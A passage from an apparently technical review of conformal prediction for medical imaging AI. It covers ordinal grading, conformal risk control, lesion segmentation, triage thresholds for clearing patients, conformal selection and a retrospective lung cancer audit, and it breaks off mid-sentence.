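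The runs of grades were longer than the sets from APS and LAC. For one network with a 90% coverage target, the runs averaged 1.51 grades at the original hospital, compared with 1.36 for APS and 1.20 for LAC. On IDRiD, where every method fell short of the target, they averaged 1.87 grades, compared with 1.65 for APS. But they included the true grade for 71.0% of patients with severe disease, compared with 43.1% for APS.

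Longer sets would raise coverage under any method, so a fairer comparison matches sets of similar length. On IDRiD, LAC with a 95% target happened to give sets about as long as the ordinal method with a 90% target:

| Network | Method and target | Average set size | Overall coverage | Coverage of severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | LAC, 95% | 1.93 | 78.9% | 56.0% |
| | Ordinal, 90% | 1.87 | 76.6% | 71.0% |
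| ResNet-50 | LAC, 95% | 2.44 | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| | Ordinal, 90% | 2.47 | 85.8% | 88.3% |

At equal length, requiring an unbroken run of grades did not improve overall coverage, but it shifted coverage towards severe disease. Severe cases made up only about 5% of the training images, and the networks often missed them. A run from moderate to proliferative disease has to include the severe grade between them, however low its probability.

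The highest grade, proliferative disease, does not benefit in this way, because no run of grades passes through it to reach another grade. EfficientNet's coverage of proliferative disease was 68.8% with the ordinal method and 70.6% with APS. The ordinal method had the highest coverage of severe disease for every network and target tested, although all the figures for severe disease are rough because they are based on 84 photographs.

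### Why the middle grades are harder

A middle grade can be confused with the grades on either side of it, while an end grade has only one neighbour. Olsson and colleagues graded 354 prostate biopsies with cancer on a five-step scale, using a separate threshold for each grade and allowing sets to skip grades. At an 80% target, 52% of the biopsies with grade 1 or 5 got a single, correct grade, but only 13% of those with grades 2, 3 or 4 did. Being by far the most common grade in training may have helped grade 1, but frequency can't explain the result for grade 5, which was rarer in training than grades 2 and 4 and still got a correct single grade 38% of the time.

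Improving coverage for one grade can enlarge the prediction sets for neighbouring grades. When Olsson and colleagues raised the coverage target for grade 1 from 67% to 85%, the number of grade 1 biopsies whose sets missed the true grade fell from 54 to 22 out of 172. But grade 1 then appeared in more of the sets for grade 2 biopsies, and the number of grade 2 biopsies given only the correct grade fell from 20 to 11 out of 62.

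Some of this uncertainty comes from disagreement among pathologists about the grades. On 87 other biopsies, each graded by 23 pathologists, the sets with an 80% coverage target included 83% of the pathologists' individual grades, and sets with more than one grade typically had two. The width of the sets therefore roughly matched the spread of the experts' grades.

Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, which used a four-step scale of how much dense tissue a breast contains. The two middle categories had the longest sets. At a 95% coverage target, 56% of sets held every category, so requiring the categories in a set to be consecutive would not have changed them. Removing these sets raised agreement between the model and the radiologists from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.72, but coverage among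 the remaining 44% was only 88%, because all the misses fell on these shorter sets, which doctors would be most inclined to trust.

To guarantee coverage within each grade, a hospital can use a separate threshold for each one and then fill any gaps in the set by adding the skipped grades. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) instead treats each grade as a hypothesis to test. Its methods produce sets with or without gaps, with coverage that holds either overall or within each grade.

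### Probabilities with two peaks

The spinal network's single-peaked probabilities may be unusual. Haas and colleagues trained ordinary networks on breast tissue images with four grades, from normal to invasive cancer, and on small retinal images with five grades. Only 33% of the breast outputs and 21% of the retinal outputs had a single peak. The rest include outputs whose second peaks were too small to matter, and far fewer of the resulting LAC sets had gaps than outputs had multiple peaks.

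Growing a run of adjacent grades outward from the most probable one can produce a set that is larger than necessary when the probabilities have two peaks. Suppose grades 0 to 4 have probabilities of 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35, and the required sum is 0.70. The run starts at grade 2 and grows down to grade 0, because grades 1 and 0 are both more probable than grade 3. Its sum is then only 0.61, and adding grade 3 raises it to just 0.65, so the run must also include grade 4 and the set holds all five grades. The run {2, 3, 4} would have been enough, with a sum of 0.79.

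The method in *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the shortest run directly and would find {2, 3, 4}. In tests on ages in photographs, motor temperatures and avocado prices, its sets were on average 14% shorter than sets built by growing a run. Without the avocado prices, the reduction was about 5%. These scales have many more steps than a medical one, which leaves more room to shorten the sets. In the spinal study, growing the run usually gave the same set as an exact search.

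The shortest run also has a drawback, because it can lose grades when the required sum rises. With the same two-peaked probabilities, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns {0, 1, 2} for a required sum of 0.60 and {2, 3, 4} for 0.70. The set for a patient with grade 1 therefore loses the true grade when the hospital asks for more coverage. The usual proof of coverage requires that sets never lose grades in this way. Zhang and colleagues prove coverage only for probabilities that fall with distance from a single peak, a condition they call "mild". Their definition also requires grades equally far from the peak to have equal probabilities, which real networks almost never produce. Coverage still stayed close to the target in their tests.

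Another approach is to force the network's predicted probabilities to have a single peak across the grades, so that even a method that ignores their order returns a set of consecutive grades. Haas and colleagues tested one such design, COPOC. On the breast images, its accuracy was 66%, compared with 84% for an ordinary network, which is a large loss in exchange for sets without gaps.

A set that skips a grade can also describe the patient accurately. New blood vessels make retinopathy proliferative even when the rest of the retina shows only moderate damage. If a photograph shows moderate damage and the only doubtful feature is a possible new vessel, the true grade may be moderate or proliferative but not severe. A set of consecutive grades would also include severe, which hides this distinction, so showing the model's probabilities beside the set may help.

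### Is a miss by one grade as bad as a miss by three?

Coverage counts every miss equally. If a patient has proliferative disease, the sets {severe} and {none, mild} are both misses, though the second is much more misleading. Haas and colleagues therefore use a score that takes account of distance along the scale, the ranked probability score. For *K* grades numbered from 0, it is

RPS(y) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

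where the sum runs over every grade *k* except the highest, F(k) is the model's probability of grade *k* or lower, and 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if the candidate grade *y* is no higher than *k* and 0 otherwise. The score is lowest at the median grade, the first at which F reaches one half, and rises on both sides, so any threshold gives an unbroken run. Calibration works as usual, and the coverage guarantee needs no assumption about peaks.

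For the patient with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.25 for grades 0 to 4, the scores are 0.43, 0.21, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.26. Grade 3 now joins the set before grade 1, because the grades above 2 have a total probability of 0.35 and those below it only 0.20.

At a 90% target, the ranked probability score gave longer sets than the shortest-run method, but its misses were closer to the set:

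| Images | Method | Average set size | Average distance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | Shortest run | 1.61 | 1.65 grades |
| | Ranked probability score | 1.79 | 1.47 grades |
| Retina | Shortest run | 2.85 | 1.36 grades |
| | Ranked probability score | 3.13 | 1.15 grades |

Haas and colleagues also combined length and distance in a single measure, in which missing by one grade counts as much as 20 extra grades of length at the 90% target. The two methods were practically tied on this measure at 90%, and the ranked probability score did somewhat better at 95%.

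They also state a theorem that, if the model's probabilities are correct, no shortest run with the required coverage has a smaller expected distance to the true grade than the one their method picks. The example patient is a counterexample. With a required sum of 0.65, the ranked probability score gives {1, 2, 3}, whose expected distance is 0.30 grades, while {2, 3, 4} is equally long and has an expected distance of 0.25. The method still tends to keep misses close to the true grade.

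Distance in grades is a crude measure of harm. The step from no disease to mild disease counts the same as the step from severe to proliferative disease, even if only the second changes the treatment. A set that is too low also counts the same as one that is too high, although missing disease is usually worse than overstating it. A hospital that can quantify these differences can use conformal risk control to limit an average loss that grows with distance, instead of limiting how often sets miss the true grade.

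## Can the guarantee count some errors as worse than others?

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalizes conformal prediction to limit an average loss instead of the share of misses. The hospital chooses the loss, a number that expresses how bad each outcome is. For the five grades of retinopathy, it could be the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set, divided by four. For a patient with proliferative disease, the set {severe} would then have a loss of 0.25 and the set {none, mild} a loss of 0.75.

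### From misses to losses

The method needs a family of lists controlled by one number, λ, where a larger λ gives longer lists. In the skin-lesion example, λ is the score threshold. The loss must never rise as the list grows, and it must have a largest possible value, B. The hospital computes the average loss of its *n* calibration patients at each λ and takes the smallest λ for which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

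With 99 calibration patients, B = 1 and α = 0.10, the average calibration loss must be at most 9/99, or about 0.091. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses among the 99 patients, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as before.

The B in the formula is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new patient's unknown loss. Suppose someone could see all 100 losses, including the new patient's, and chose the smallest λ at which their average was at most 0.10. Under exchangeability, each of the 100 patients is equally likely to be the new one, so the new patient's expected loss at that λ is at most 0.10. The hospital's λ can't be smaller, because B is at least as large as the loss it replaces. A larger λ can't increase the loss, so the limit also holds for the hospital's λ.

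The rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. If the patients are independent and their losses don't jump at the same λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.08 in this example.

The proof fails for a loss that can rise as the list grows, such as one that adds a penalty for each unnecessary biopsy. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each patient's loss at a given λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger one, but this gives useful lists only if the loss nearly always falls as the list grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on the standard rule and keeps the same kind of bound.

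### A limit for one hospital's threshold

Like marginal coverage, this bound holds on average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method with a guarantee for the λ the hospital actually uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss among its future patients is at most α. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the true average loss at each λ and picks the smallest λ at and above which that limit stays below α.

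In the simplest version, the average calibration loss must be below α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With α = 0.10, δ = 0.10 and losses between 0 and 1, the two methods allow these average losses:

| Calibration patients | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling sets, simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.091 | none is low enough |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

With 99 patients, the simplest version would list every diagnosis for everyone. Bates and colleagues recommend tighter confidence limits and estimate that about 1,000 cases are enough for a target of 0.10 and about 10,000 for a target of 0.001. For plain misses, an exact calculation with 99 patients gives the stricter threshold mentioned earlier, the 94th smallest score. Like the earlier guarantees for a single threshold, this one requires independent patients.

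### Why a weighted average can still miss every melanoma

In a brain scan example, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to missing a stroke and 0.1 to missing a normal scan. A skin clinic could assign a loss of 1 to missing a melanoma and 0.1 to missing a benign lesion, such as a keratosis. The method then adds diagnoses to the list in order of loss multiplied by probability, highest first. If the model's probabilities are right, no other method with an average loss as low produces shorter lists on average.

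This order helps get dangerous diagnoses onto the list when the model assigns them a low probability. If a patient has a probability of 0.71 for nevus and 0.14 for melanoma, the products are 0.071 and 0.14, so melanoma joins the list first. With plain probabilities and a cutoff of 0.15, melanoma was left off.

However, the guarantee itself gives melanoma patients very little protection. If melanoma makes up 2% of cases, missing all of them adds only 0.02 to the average loss. The lists could omit every melanoma and 82% of the benign diagnoses and still meet a limit of 0.10. Even if every list were empty, the average loss would be only 0.118.

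For a disease with prevalence π and cost *w*, a limit of α on the average loss guarantees only that

share of the disease's cases missed ≤ α / (πw)

To guarantee that the lists miss at most 10% of melanomas, the clinic would need α = 0.002, which requires at least 499 calibration patients, the same minimum as for ordinary coverage. Raising the loss for a missed melanoma to 100 doesn't reduce that number. The minimum is B/α − 1, where B is the largest possible loss, and although the clinic could then use α = 0.2, B would also rise to 100.

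Bates and colleagues tested weighted losses on everyday photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They drew the costs at random between 0 and 1 and ordered the labels by probability alone. The average loss met its target, which confirms that the calibration works, but the experiment didn't test whether it protects a rare label with a high cost.

### Separate limits for the errors that matter

A better remedy is to set a separate limit for melanoma. For each limit, the clinic finds the λ that satisfies it, then uses the largest λ. All the limits hold because a larger λ can't increase any of the losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any number of limits. With 39 melanoma patients in the calibration set and a 10% limit, the lists may miss melanoma in at most three of the 39. The result resembles class-conditional calibration, except that a shared λ lengthens the lists for every diagnosis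 even when only the melanoma limit requires longer lists.

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) compares a single average limit with separate limits in surgery. During a gallbladder removal, the surgeon should have a clear view of the anatomy before clipping anything. The researchers' program checks the video and either confirms that view or prompts the surgeon to verify it. Three experts rated each video, and Xiang and colleagues call an inadequate view "disputed" if one of the three judged it adequate.

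With a 10% limit on the average rate of false confirmations, the program wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed test videos, or 21%. Separate limits, including one for disputed videos, reduced the wrong confirmations to 2 of 39, but 39 videos are too few to show that the true rate is below 10%. The share of adequate videos that the program confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. About half of all confirmations were still of inadequate views, because none of these limits applies to that share.

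A more accurate program would not necessarily help. Xiang and colleagues prove, under a simple model of how the experts vote, that among rules with the same average rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms the most adequate videos also confirms the most disputed ones. This is because disputed videos are the inadequate ones that look most like adequate ones. Each separate limit also needs enough cases in its group. A 10% limit needs at least 22 cases to hold with 90% probability, and at least nine to hold only on average.

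### Outlining a lesion

Segmentation programs mark which pixels of an image belong to a lesion or an organ, so the prediction set is a region instead of a list. A larger λ adds less probable pixels to the region. The usual loss is the share of the lesion's pixels that the region misses.

The standard example, from the 2022 paper that introduced conformal risk control, is finding polyps in images of the gut. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an existing network on 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed per image. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

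An average miss of 10% could mean that every region misses a tenth of its lesion, or that the program misses one lesion in ten completely. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) addresses this by limiting the share of scans with a large miss. A hospital might require that the program miss no more than 10% of the lesion in at least 90% of scans. This is the same as limiting the average loss, where each scan's loss is 1 if the miss exceeds the tolerance and 0 if it doesn't.

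The loss also has to change if small lesions are to count as much as large ones. Suppose an image contains one polyp of 900 pixels and another of 100, and the region covers the first but misses the second. The region misses only 10% of the polyp pixels but half of the polyps. In their 2021 experiment, Bates and colleagues therefore computed the share of each polyp that was missed and averaged over the polyps in the image, which gives this image a loss of 50%. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) instead limits the share of errors that carry no warning, with separate limits for pixels near the predicted outline and pixels away from it. These limits still allow some errors without a warning, and those could include a missed lesion.

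The same choice arises when a program has to find lesions without outlining them. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, describe two lung scans, one where the program finds 9 of 10 nodules and one where it finds 1 of 2. The program finds 83% of all the nodules but an average of only 70% per scan. They used the average per scan because pooling the nodules gives little weight to patients who have few.

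Their system found 91.35% of the nodules per scan, with 2.25 false alarms per scan, when they counted only nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. It could not find nodules marked by a single radiologist without producing far too many false alarms. The loss is also undefined for scans with no nodules, so the guarantee covers only patients who have at least one. The main gain is the guarantee, since Hulsman and colleagues acknowledge that, with a reasonable number of calibration scans, the threshold often differs little from one chosen by the usual methods.

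### How large the regions become

A region that covers enough of the lesion may be too large to use. Networks often give pixels probabilities close to 0 or 1, so including the lesion pixels that a network wrongly scored near 0 may require a cutoff so low that the region covers much of the image.

Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, smooth the probabilities before calibrating. For each pixel, they find the 20 pixels that look most similar according to a large pretrained vision model, then replace its probability with a weighted average of theirs. They repeat the averaging ten times. They compared this with standard conformal risk control and with a method that adds a margin of fixed width around the network's outline, using a 10% limit and 20 calibration images:

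| Organ | Method | Share of organ covered | Size relative to the network's outline | Overlap with the true organ (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | Standard | 93.6% | 51 times | 0.12 |
| | Fixed margin | 98.0% | 17 times | 0.25 |
| | Smoothed | 92.3% | 4.3 times | 0.50 |
| Right heart chamber | Standard | 95.7% | 2.4 times | 0.60 |
| | Fixed margin | 98.1% | 2.6 times | 0.56 |
| | Smoothed | 96.2% | 1.4 times | 0.81 |

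The network's outline of the pancreas covered only 58% of the organ, which is why the standard region had to grow so much. The small calibration set enlarged it further, because with 20 images the average calibration loss has to be at most 5.5% to meet a 10% limit. In heart ultrasound images, using 100 calibration images instead of 20 reduced the smoothed method's coverage from 95.4% to 92.4% and improved the overlap.

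Smoothing is a large improvement, but Gaillochet and colleagues chose its settings on the same 20 images they used to set the threshold. This technically breaks the guarantee, although average coverage stayed between 92% and 96% in their tests at this limit. For the pancreas and the MRI scans of the heart, they also used only the slice where the organ appeared largest, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on small lesions.

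Building the risk limit into training can also reduce the number of wrongly marked pixels. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) retrained the polyp network this way and cut the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average. When marking too much is the more serious error, the guarantee can limit false positives instead. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, shrink the marked region until the share of false-positive pixels stays below a tolerance with high probability. Limits on pixel errors don't directly give a range for a measurement a radiologist may need, such as a lesion's diameter. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2026), in *ConRad*, calibrate such ranges directly for 171 measurements of size, brightness and texture, with coverage close to 90%.

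### Stricter targets for misplaced catheters

A hospital can also treat errors unequally without a loss function, by setting a different miscoverage rate for each finding. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (Hui, 2025) does this for tubes and catheters, which can cause serious harm when misplaced. For each of 11 findings, the program returns {present}, {absent}, both or neither. Hui set the miscoverage rate at 1% for the presence of seven critical findings and 10% for everything else.

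Coverage was 99.29% for the critical findings and 90.68% overall. But 90.4% of the 2,958 test images needed a specialist's review, 9.5% had a finding that called for immediate action, and the program cleared none as normal. Hui describes the review rate as appropriate caution. The rate also reflects a fairly weak model, whose average AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the winner of the public competition that supplied the images.

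Of the 1,523 images with a critical finding, 12 had a set that left out such a finding. Hui attributes these misses to "appropriate uncertainty rather than dangerous overconfidence", but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. A set that omits "present" must be either empty or {absent}, and Hui reports no empty sets for critical findings. The program must therefore have given {absent} for a finding that was present, though its other sets for the same tube may still have prompted a review.

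### Building the costs into the list

A method can also consider how undesirable each possible set is when choosing which diagnoses to list, while still guaranteeing only ordinary coverage. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) lets the user give each set a score for this, with higher scores for worse sets. One of its methods adds a penalty based on that score to an existing conformal method, and the resulting sets often score much lower than standard ones. The guarantee still protects melanoma patients no better than ordinary coverage does.

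*COINS* (2026) applies costs to a sequence of tests. In its dermatology example, the program can settle a case on clinical features alone or wait for a biopsy. When someone enters a higher price for biopsies, the cost-aware method allots more of the permitted exclusions to the first stage, so it settles more cases without a biopsy.

### Who sets the weights?

Little clinical evidence supports the weights in these studies. The 1,000 to 1 ratio in the stroke example is only an illustration, and the photograph experiment used random costs. Hui's critical findings include "borderline" tubes, which usually still work adequately, as well as "abnormal" ones, which need immediate repositioning. Both get the same 1% limit, which probably sends more images to review than a limit on only the dangerous cases would.

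The right weights also depend on what the program is for. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* notes that more false alarms are acceptable in triage if fewer tumours are missed, while treatment planning needs higher specificity and more precise outlines. A program calibrated with weights for one use may therefore be unsuitable for another in the same hospital.

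Evidence for the weights would have to come from patient outcomes, such as how much a delayed melanoma diagnosis shortens life. Even with that evidence, standard conformal risk control can't include the harm of unnecessary biopsies, because its loss can't rise as the list of diagnoses grows. The hospital has to weigh that harm separately when it chooses α. An average loss of 0.05 on a scale of invented weights also means little to a clinician. A limit such as "miss at most 5% of melanomas" is easier to debate, and staff can check it by counting missed melanomas.

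## Can cases be cleared without a clinician under a guarantee?

Under a limit such as "miss at most 5% of melanomas", someone still has to read every list. A hospital short of radiologists might prefer software that clears the plainly negative cases without anyone looking at them. With prediction sets, the obvious rule is to clear every patient whose set is {negative} and send everyone else to a clinician. But 99% coverage doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of the cleared patients have the disease.

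### Clearing every patient whose set is {negative}

Mehrtens and colleagues found several publications that accept only singletons to raise a classifier's accuracy. A more recent example is *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026), which treats a set with both cancer subtypes as an abstention and a set with one subtype as a decision.

Coverage is measured over all patients, not only those the clinic acts on. In the two-label example from Mehrtens and colleagues, both methods have 90% coverage and give 10% of patients a wrong single label. The first method also gives 80% of patients a correct single label, while the second gives no correct single labels. A clinic that acts on every single label would therefore be wrong for 11% of those patients (10 of every 90) with the first method and for all of them with the second.

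If the clinic clears a share *r* of its patients, coverage guarantees only that

share of cleared patients with the disease ≤ α / r

With 90% coverage and 20% of patients cleared, up to half of the cleared patients could have the disease.

In the skin-lesion experiment, the singletons were right more often than the target required. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose most confident predictions tend to be its most accurate. Conformal prediction does not control how many singletons there are or how accurate they are, so a clinic could just as well pick the most confident predictions directly.

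The rule can also fail badly, as Jin and Candès (2022) found in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* with molecules tested against HIV. Only 3% of the molecules were active, and each prediction set was empty, {active} or {active, inactive}. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the molecules with the set {active} were inactive. At least 70% had to be, because about 10% of all molecules got that set and only 3% were active. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% of the molecules with the set {active} were inactive.

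### Testing a threshold by counting its errors

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification instead, in which the program gives a single label when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The threshold is set by counting errors among the calibration cases with confidence above it, so the guarantee applies to the cases the program labels.

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, built a triage system this way. It uses two thresholds on the model's predicted risk instead of prediction sets. It labels a scan positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one and uncertain in between. The hospital chooses a minimum positive predictive value (the share of positive labels that are correct) and a minimum negative predictive value (the share of negative labels that are correct).

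For each possible lower threshold, the method counts how many calibration scans that threshold would clear and how many of those are abnormal. It then uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence limit for the true share of abnormal scans among those cleared. The method picks the threshold that clears the most scans while keeping this limit within the permitted share at that threshold and every stricter one. It sets the upper threshold in the same way.

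The number of scans this takes depends on the target. If none of the cleared calibration scans is abnormal, these are the smallest numbers that give 95% confidence at a single threshold:

| Negative predictive value | Cleared calibration scans needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the system on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, using an existing model that detects bleeding and other major abnormalities. The main dataset had 9,122 consecutive exams. Software extracted the labels from radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. With targets of 90% for positive calls and 95% for negative ones, the system left 14% of the test exams undecided. It gave 8 false positives (5% of its positive calls), whereas a single threshold with the same negative predictive value would have given 233 (45%).

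Those percentages imply that positive calls fell from about 520 to about 160, and correct positive calls from about 285 to about 150. Most of the lost correct calls presumably moved to the undecided group, where a radiologist would still find them. The urgent list is therefore more reliable, but the model is no better at detecting cases.

On a separate set of 827 exams, each closely reviewed by a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience, the positive predictive value held but the negative predictive value did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration scans had been labeled less carefully, so some abnormal scans were probably labeled negative. Such errors are a serious weakness for a clearing rule, because an abnormality that the original radiologist overlooked makes an unsafe threshold look safe.

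A rule that a neuroradiologist designed by hand did about as well on the 827 exams, with a positive predictive value of 92%, which fell to 70% on the larger dataset. The advantage of conformal triage is that a hospital can recompute the thresholds when its patients change.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong cases among those selected. Jin and Candès developed it for picking promising drugs and job applicants, and they also mention filtering out low-risk patients. To clear patients, a clinic would follow these steps:

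1. Rank the *m* new patients by the model's probability that they are healthy, highest first.
2. For each new patient, count the diseased calibration patients, *d*, whom the model rated as healthier than this one.
3. Compute the p-value (1 + d) / (n + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration patients, healthy ones included.
4. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, where *q* is the permitted false discovery rate, and clear the *k* patients at the top of the ranking.

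These steps use the score that Jin and Candès recommend for two outcomes. The last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once.

Suppose a clinic has 999 calibration patients and 100 new ones, and allows 2% of the cleared patients to have the disease:

| Patients cleared | Diseased calibration patients rated healthier | p-value | Limit | Allowed? |
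|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.004 | yes |
| 50 | 8 | 0.009 | 0.010 | yes |
| 60 | 14 | 0.015 | 0.012 | no |

If 50 is the largest number that passes, the clinic clears 50 patients. The p-value of 0.009 estimates the share of all patients who have the disease but look at least this healthy. Dividing it by the share cleared, 0.50, gives an estimated disease rate of 1.8% among the cleared patients.

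Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate is at most *q* when the calibration and new patients are independent draws from one population, and extend the proof to a form of exchangeability. The limit holds on average over batches of patients and calibration sets, so a particular batch can exceed it. Conformal triage gives a stronger guarantee, because its limit holds with high probability for the threshold the hospital uses.

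*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) describes a method that still uses prediction sets. The user defines which sets are informative, for example singletons, and the method reports only informative sets while limiting the expected share of reported sets that omit the true label.

### Acting on some patients and deferring the rest

Conformal selection gives no information about the patients it doesn't select. *Act or Defer* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik, 2026) describes StratCP, which first selects patients for a confident call, such as a particular diagnosis, with a limit on the false discovery rate. It then defers the remaining patients and gives each of them a prediction set.

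The ordinary threshold doesn't guarantee the target coverage for deferred patients, because they are the harder cases. Suppose the sets have 95% coverage overall, and the program acts on 60% of patients, whose sets contain the correct diagnosis 99% of the time. Coverage among the other 40% is 89%. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to the calibration patients too, and computes the sets for deferred patients using only the calibration patients it would also have deferred, so the coverage target holds among deferred patients.

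Jin and colleagues tested StratCP with large pretrained models for retinal images and tissue slides, allowing an error rate of up to 5% among the selected patients. They compared it with standard conformal prediction, which acted on every singleton prediction set, according to their poster, *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*.

With 39 possible eye conditions, StratCP selected 119.2 patients on average and was wrong for 4.8% of them. The singleton rule selected 97.5 and was wrong for 4.0%. Both stayed within the error limit, and StratCP selected 22% more patients. But these averages imply that it was wrong for about 8% of the additional patients. The limit applies to the selected group as a whole, and the last patients added have the least certain diagnoses. In the published code, this test uses one limit for all 39 conditions, so the errors could cluster in a few of them. StratCP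 can instead set a separate limit for each diagnosis.

The singleton rule did exceed the limit in a brain tumour task. The models predicted from a tissue slide whether a tumour had a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps determine the type of tumour. Among the patients selected as having the mutation, the singleton rule was wrong for 9.6% and StratCP for 4.6%. Another test aimed to select patients with glioma, a common family of brain tumours, who would survive at least 18 months. StratCP selected 36.6 patients on average and was right for 95.4% of them, while standard conformal prediction selected only 2.1.

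In their poster, Jin and colleagues project that settling a glioblastoma case from the ordinary stained slide, without molecular tests, would save about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650. They leave prospective trials to future work. A version of *Act or Defer* for electronic health records (2026) reports that the limits also held when models predicted new diagnoses and laboratory results, and that the gains were largest for rarer and higher-stakes outcomes.

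StratCP can also use a utility graph to make the deferred patients' sets more coherent. Each diagnosis is a point in the graph, and links are weighted by how useful it is to list the two diagnoses together. Neighbouring grades of retinopathy, or two eye conditions with the same treatment, could be strongly linked. The method starts with the most probable diagnosis and keeps adding the one with the best combination of probability and links to those already listed. It calibrates after fixing this order, so coverage is unaffected.

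If a patient's most probable diagnosis is moderate retinopathy, for example, the graph can add severe retinopathy to the set before a slightly more probable but unrelated condition. That makes the set easier to act on, but it could also delay adding a dangerous diagnosis that has little in common with the others, so a hospital would have to choose the weights with such diagnoses in mind.

### The lung cancer audit

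In their May 2026 audit of lung cancer patients, Li and colleagues asked how many patients who later died a clearing rule would have released without review. They trained models on one group of patients to predict death within two years, then applied them to the 123 patients in another group, of whom 28 died. Each prediction set led to one of three actions:

- {survives}: release without review.
- {dies}: flag for urgent review.
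- Both labels or neither: defer to ordinary review.

They counted flagged patients as reviewed, because urgent cases also take a clinician's time. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the rule.

Deaths were less common in the new group than in the training group, so Li and colleagues corrected the predicted risks. They added the same number, *b*, to everyone's log-odds of death, choosing *b* so that the average predicted risk matched the observed death rate. A correction that lowers a predicted risk of 30% to 15%, for example, also lowers a risk of 60% to 38%.

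The audit needed outcomes for three purposes, and using the same patients twice would have made the rule look better than it was. Li and colleagues therefore divided the 123 patients at random into 31 for fitting the correction, 31 for setting the conformal threshold and 61 for measuring the results. They repeated this 200 times. They measured the share of patients sent to review, the share of deaths released (among patients who died, how many the rule released) and the death rate among released patients. One model used clinical data, and the other used radiomics, which are measurements computed from scans. All the results are for a 90% coverage target:

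| Model | Threshold | Sent to review | Deaths released | Death rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | One, before correction | 100% | 0% | none released |
| | One, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| | One per outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Radiomics | One, before correction | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| | One, after correction | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| | One per outcome | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

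By the usual measures, the correction worked well for the clinical model, cutting review by more than half while overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But in a typical test group of 61 patients, the corrected rule cleared about 35 without review, and about five of those died within two years. Results also varied widely between splits, and in the worst 5% of splits the rule cleared at least 77% of the patients who died.

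The correction lowered everyone's predicted risk, including that of patients who went on to die. It also improved the survivors' scores, which largely determined the shared threshold, so the threshold tightened and many sets no longer included "dies". With a separate threshold for each outcome, the correction leaves the sets unchanged because it keeps patients in the same order within each outcome. Separate thresholds protected the patients who died, but mainly by sending almost everyone to review.

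Two other methods did no better. Risk-controlling prediction sets sent every patient to review with either model. Prevalence weights also sent every patient to review with the clinical model, but with the radiomics model they sent only 8.0% and released 84.5% of the patients who died. Changing the coverage target either sent more patients to review and released fewer of those who died, or did the reverse.

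Li and colleagues excluded 88 of the original 211 patients because their records were incomplete or their follow-up ended before two years. The audit's design is more useful than its numbers, because any hospital can count the diseased patients its rule would have released, provided it keeps some labelled cases out of both the correction and the calibration.

### A guarantee among the cleared or among the diseased?

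With separate thresholds, the radiomics model released only 1.9% of the patients who died, yet 16.8% of the patients it released died. Both figures describe the same error, but they divide it by different groups:

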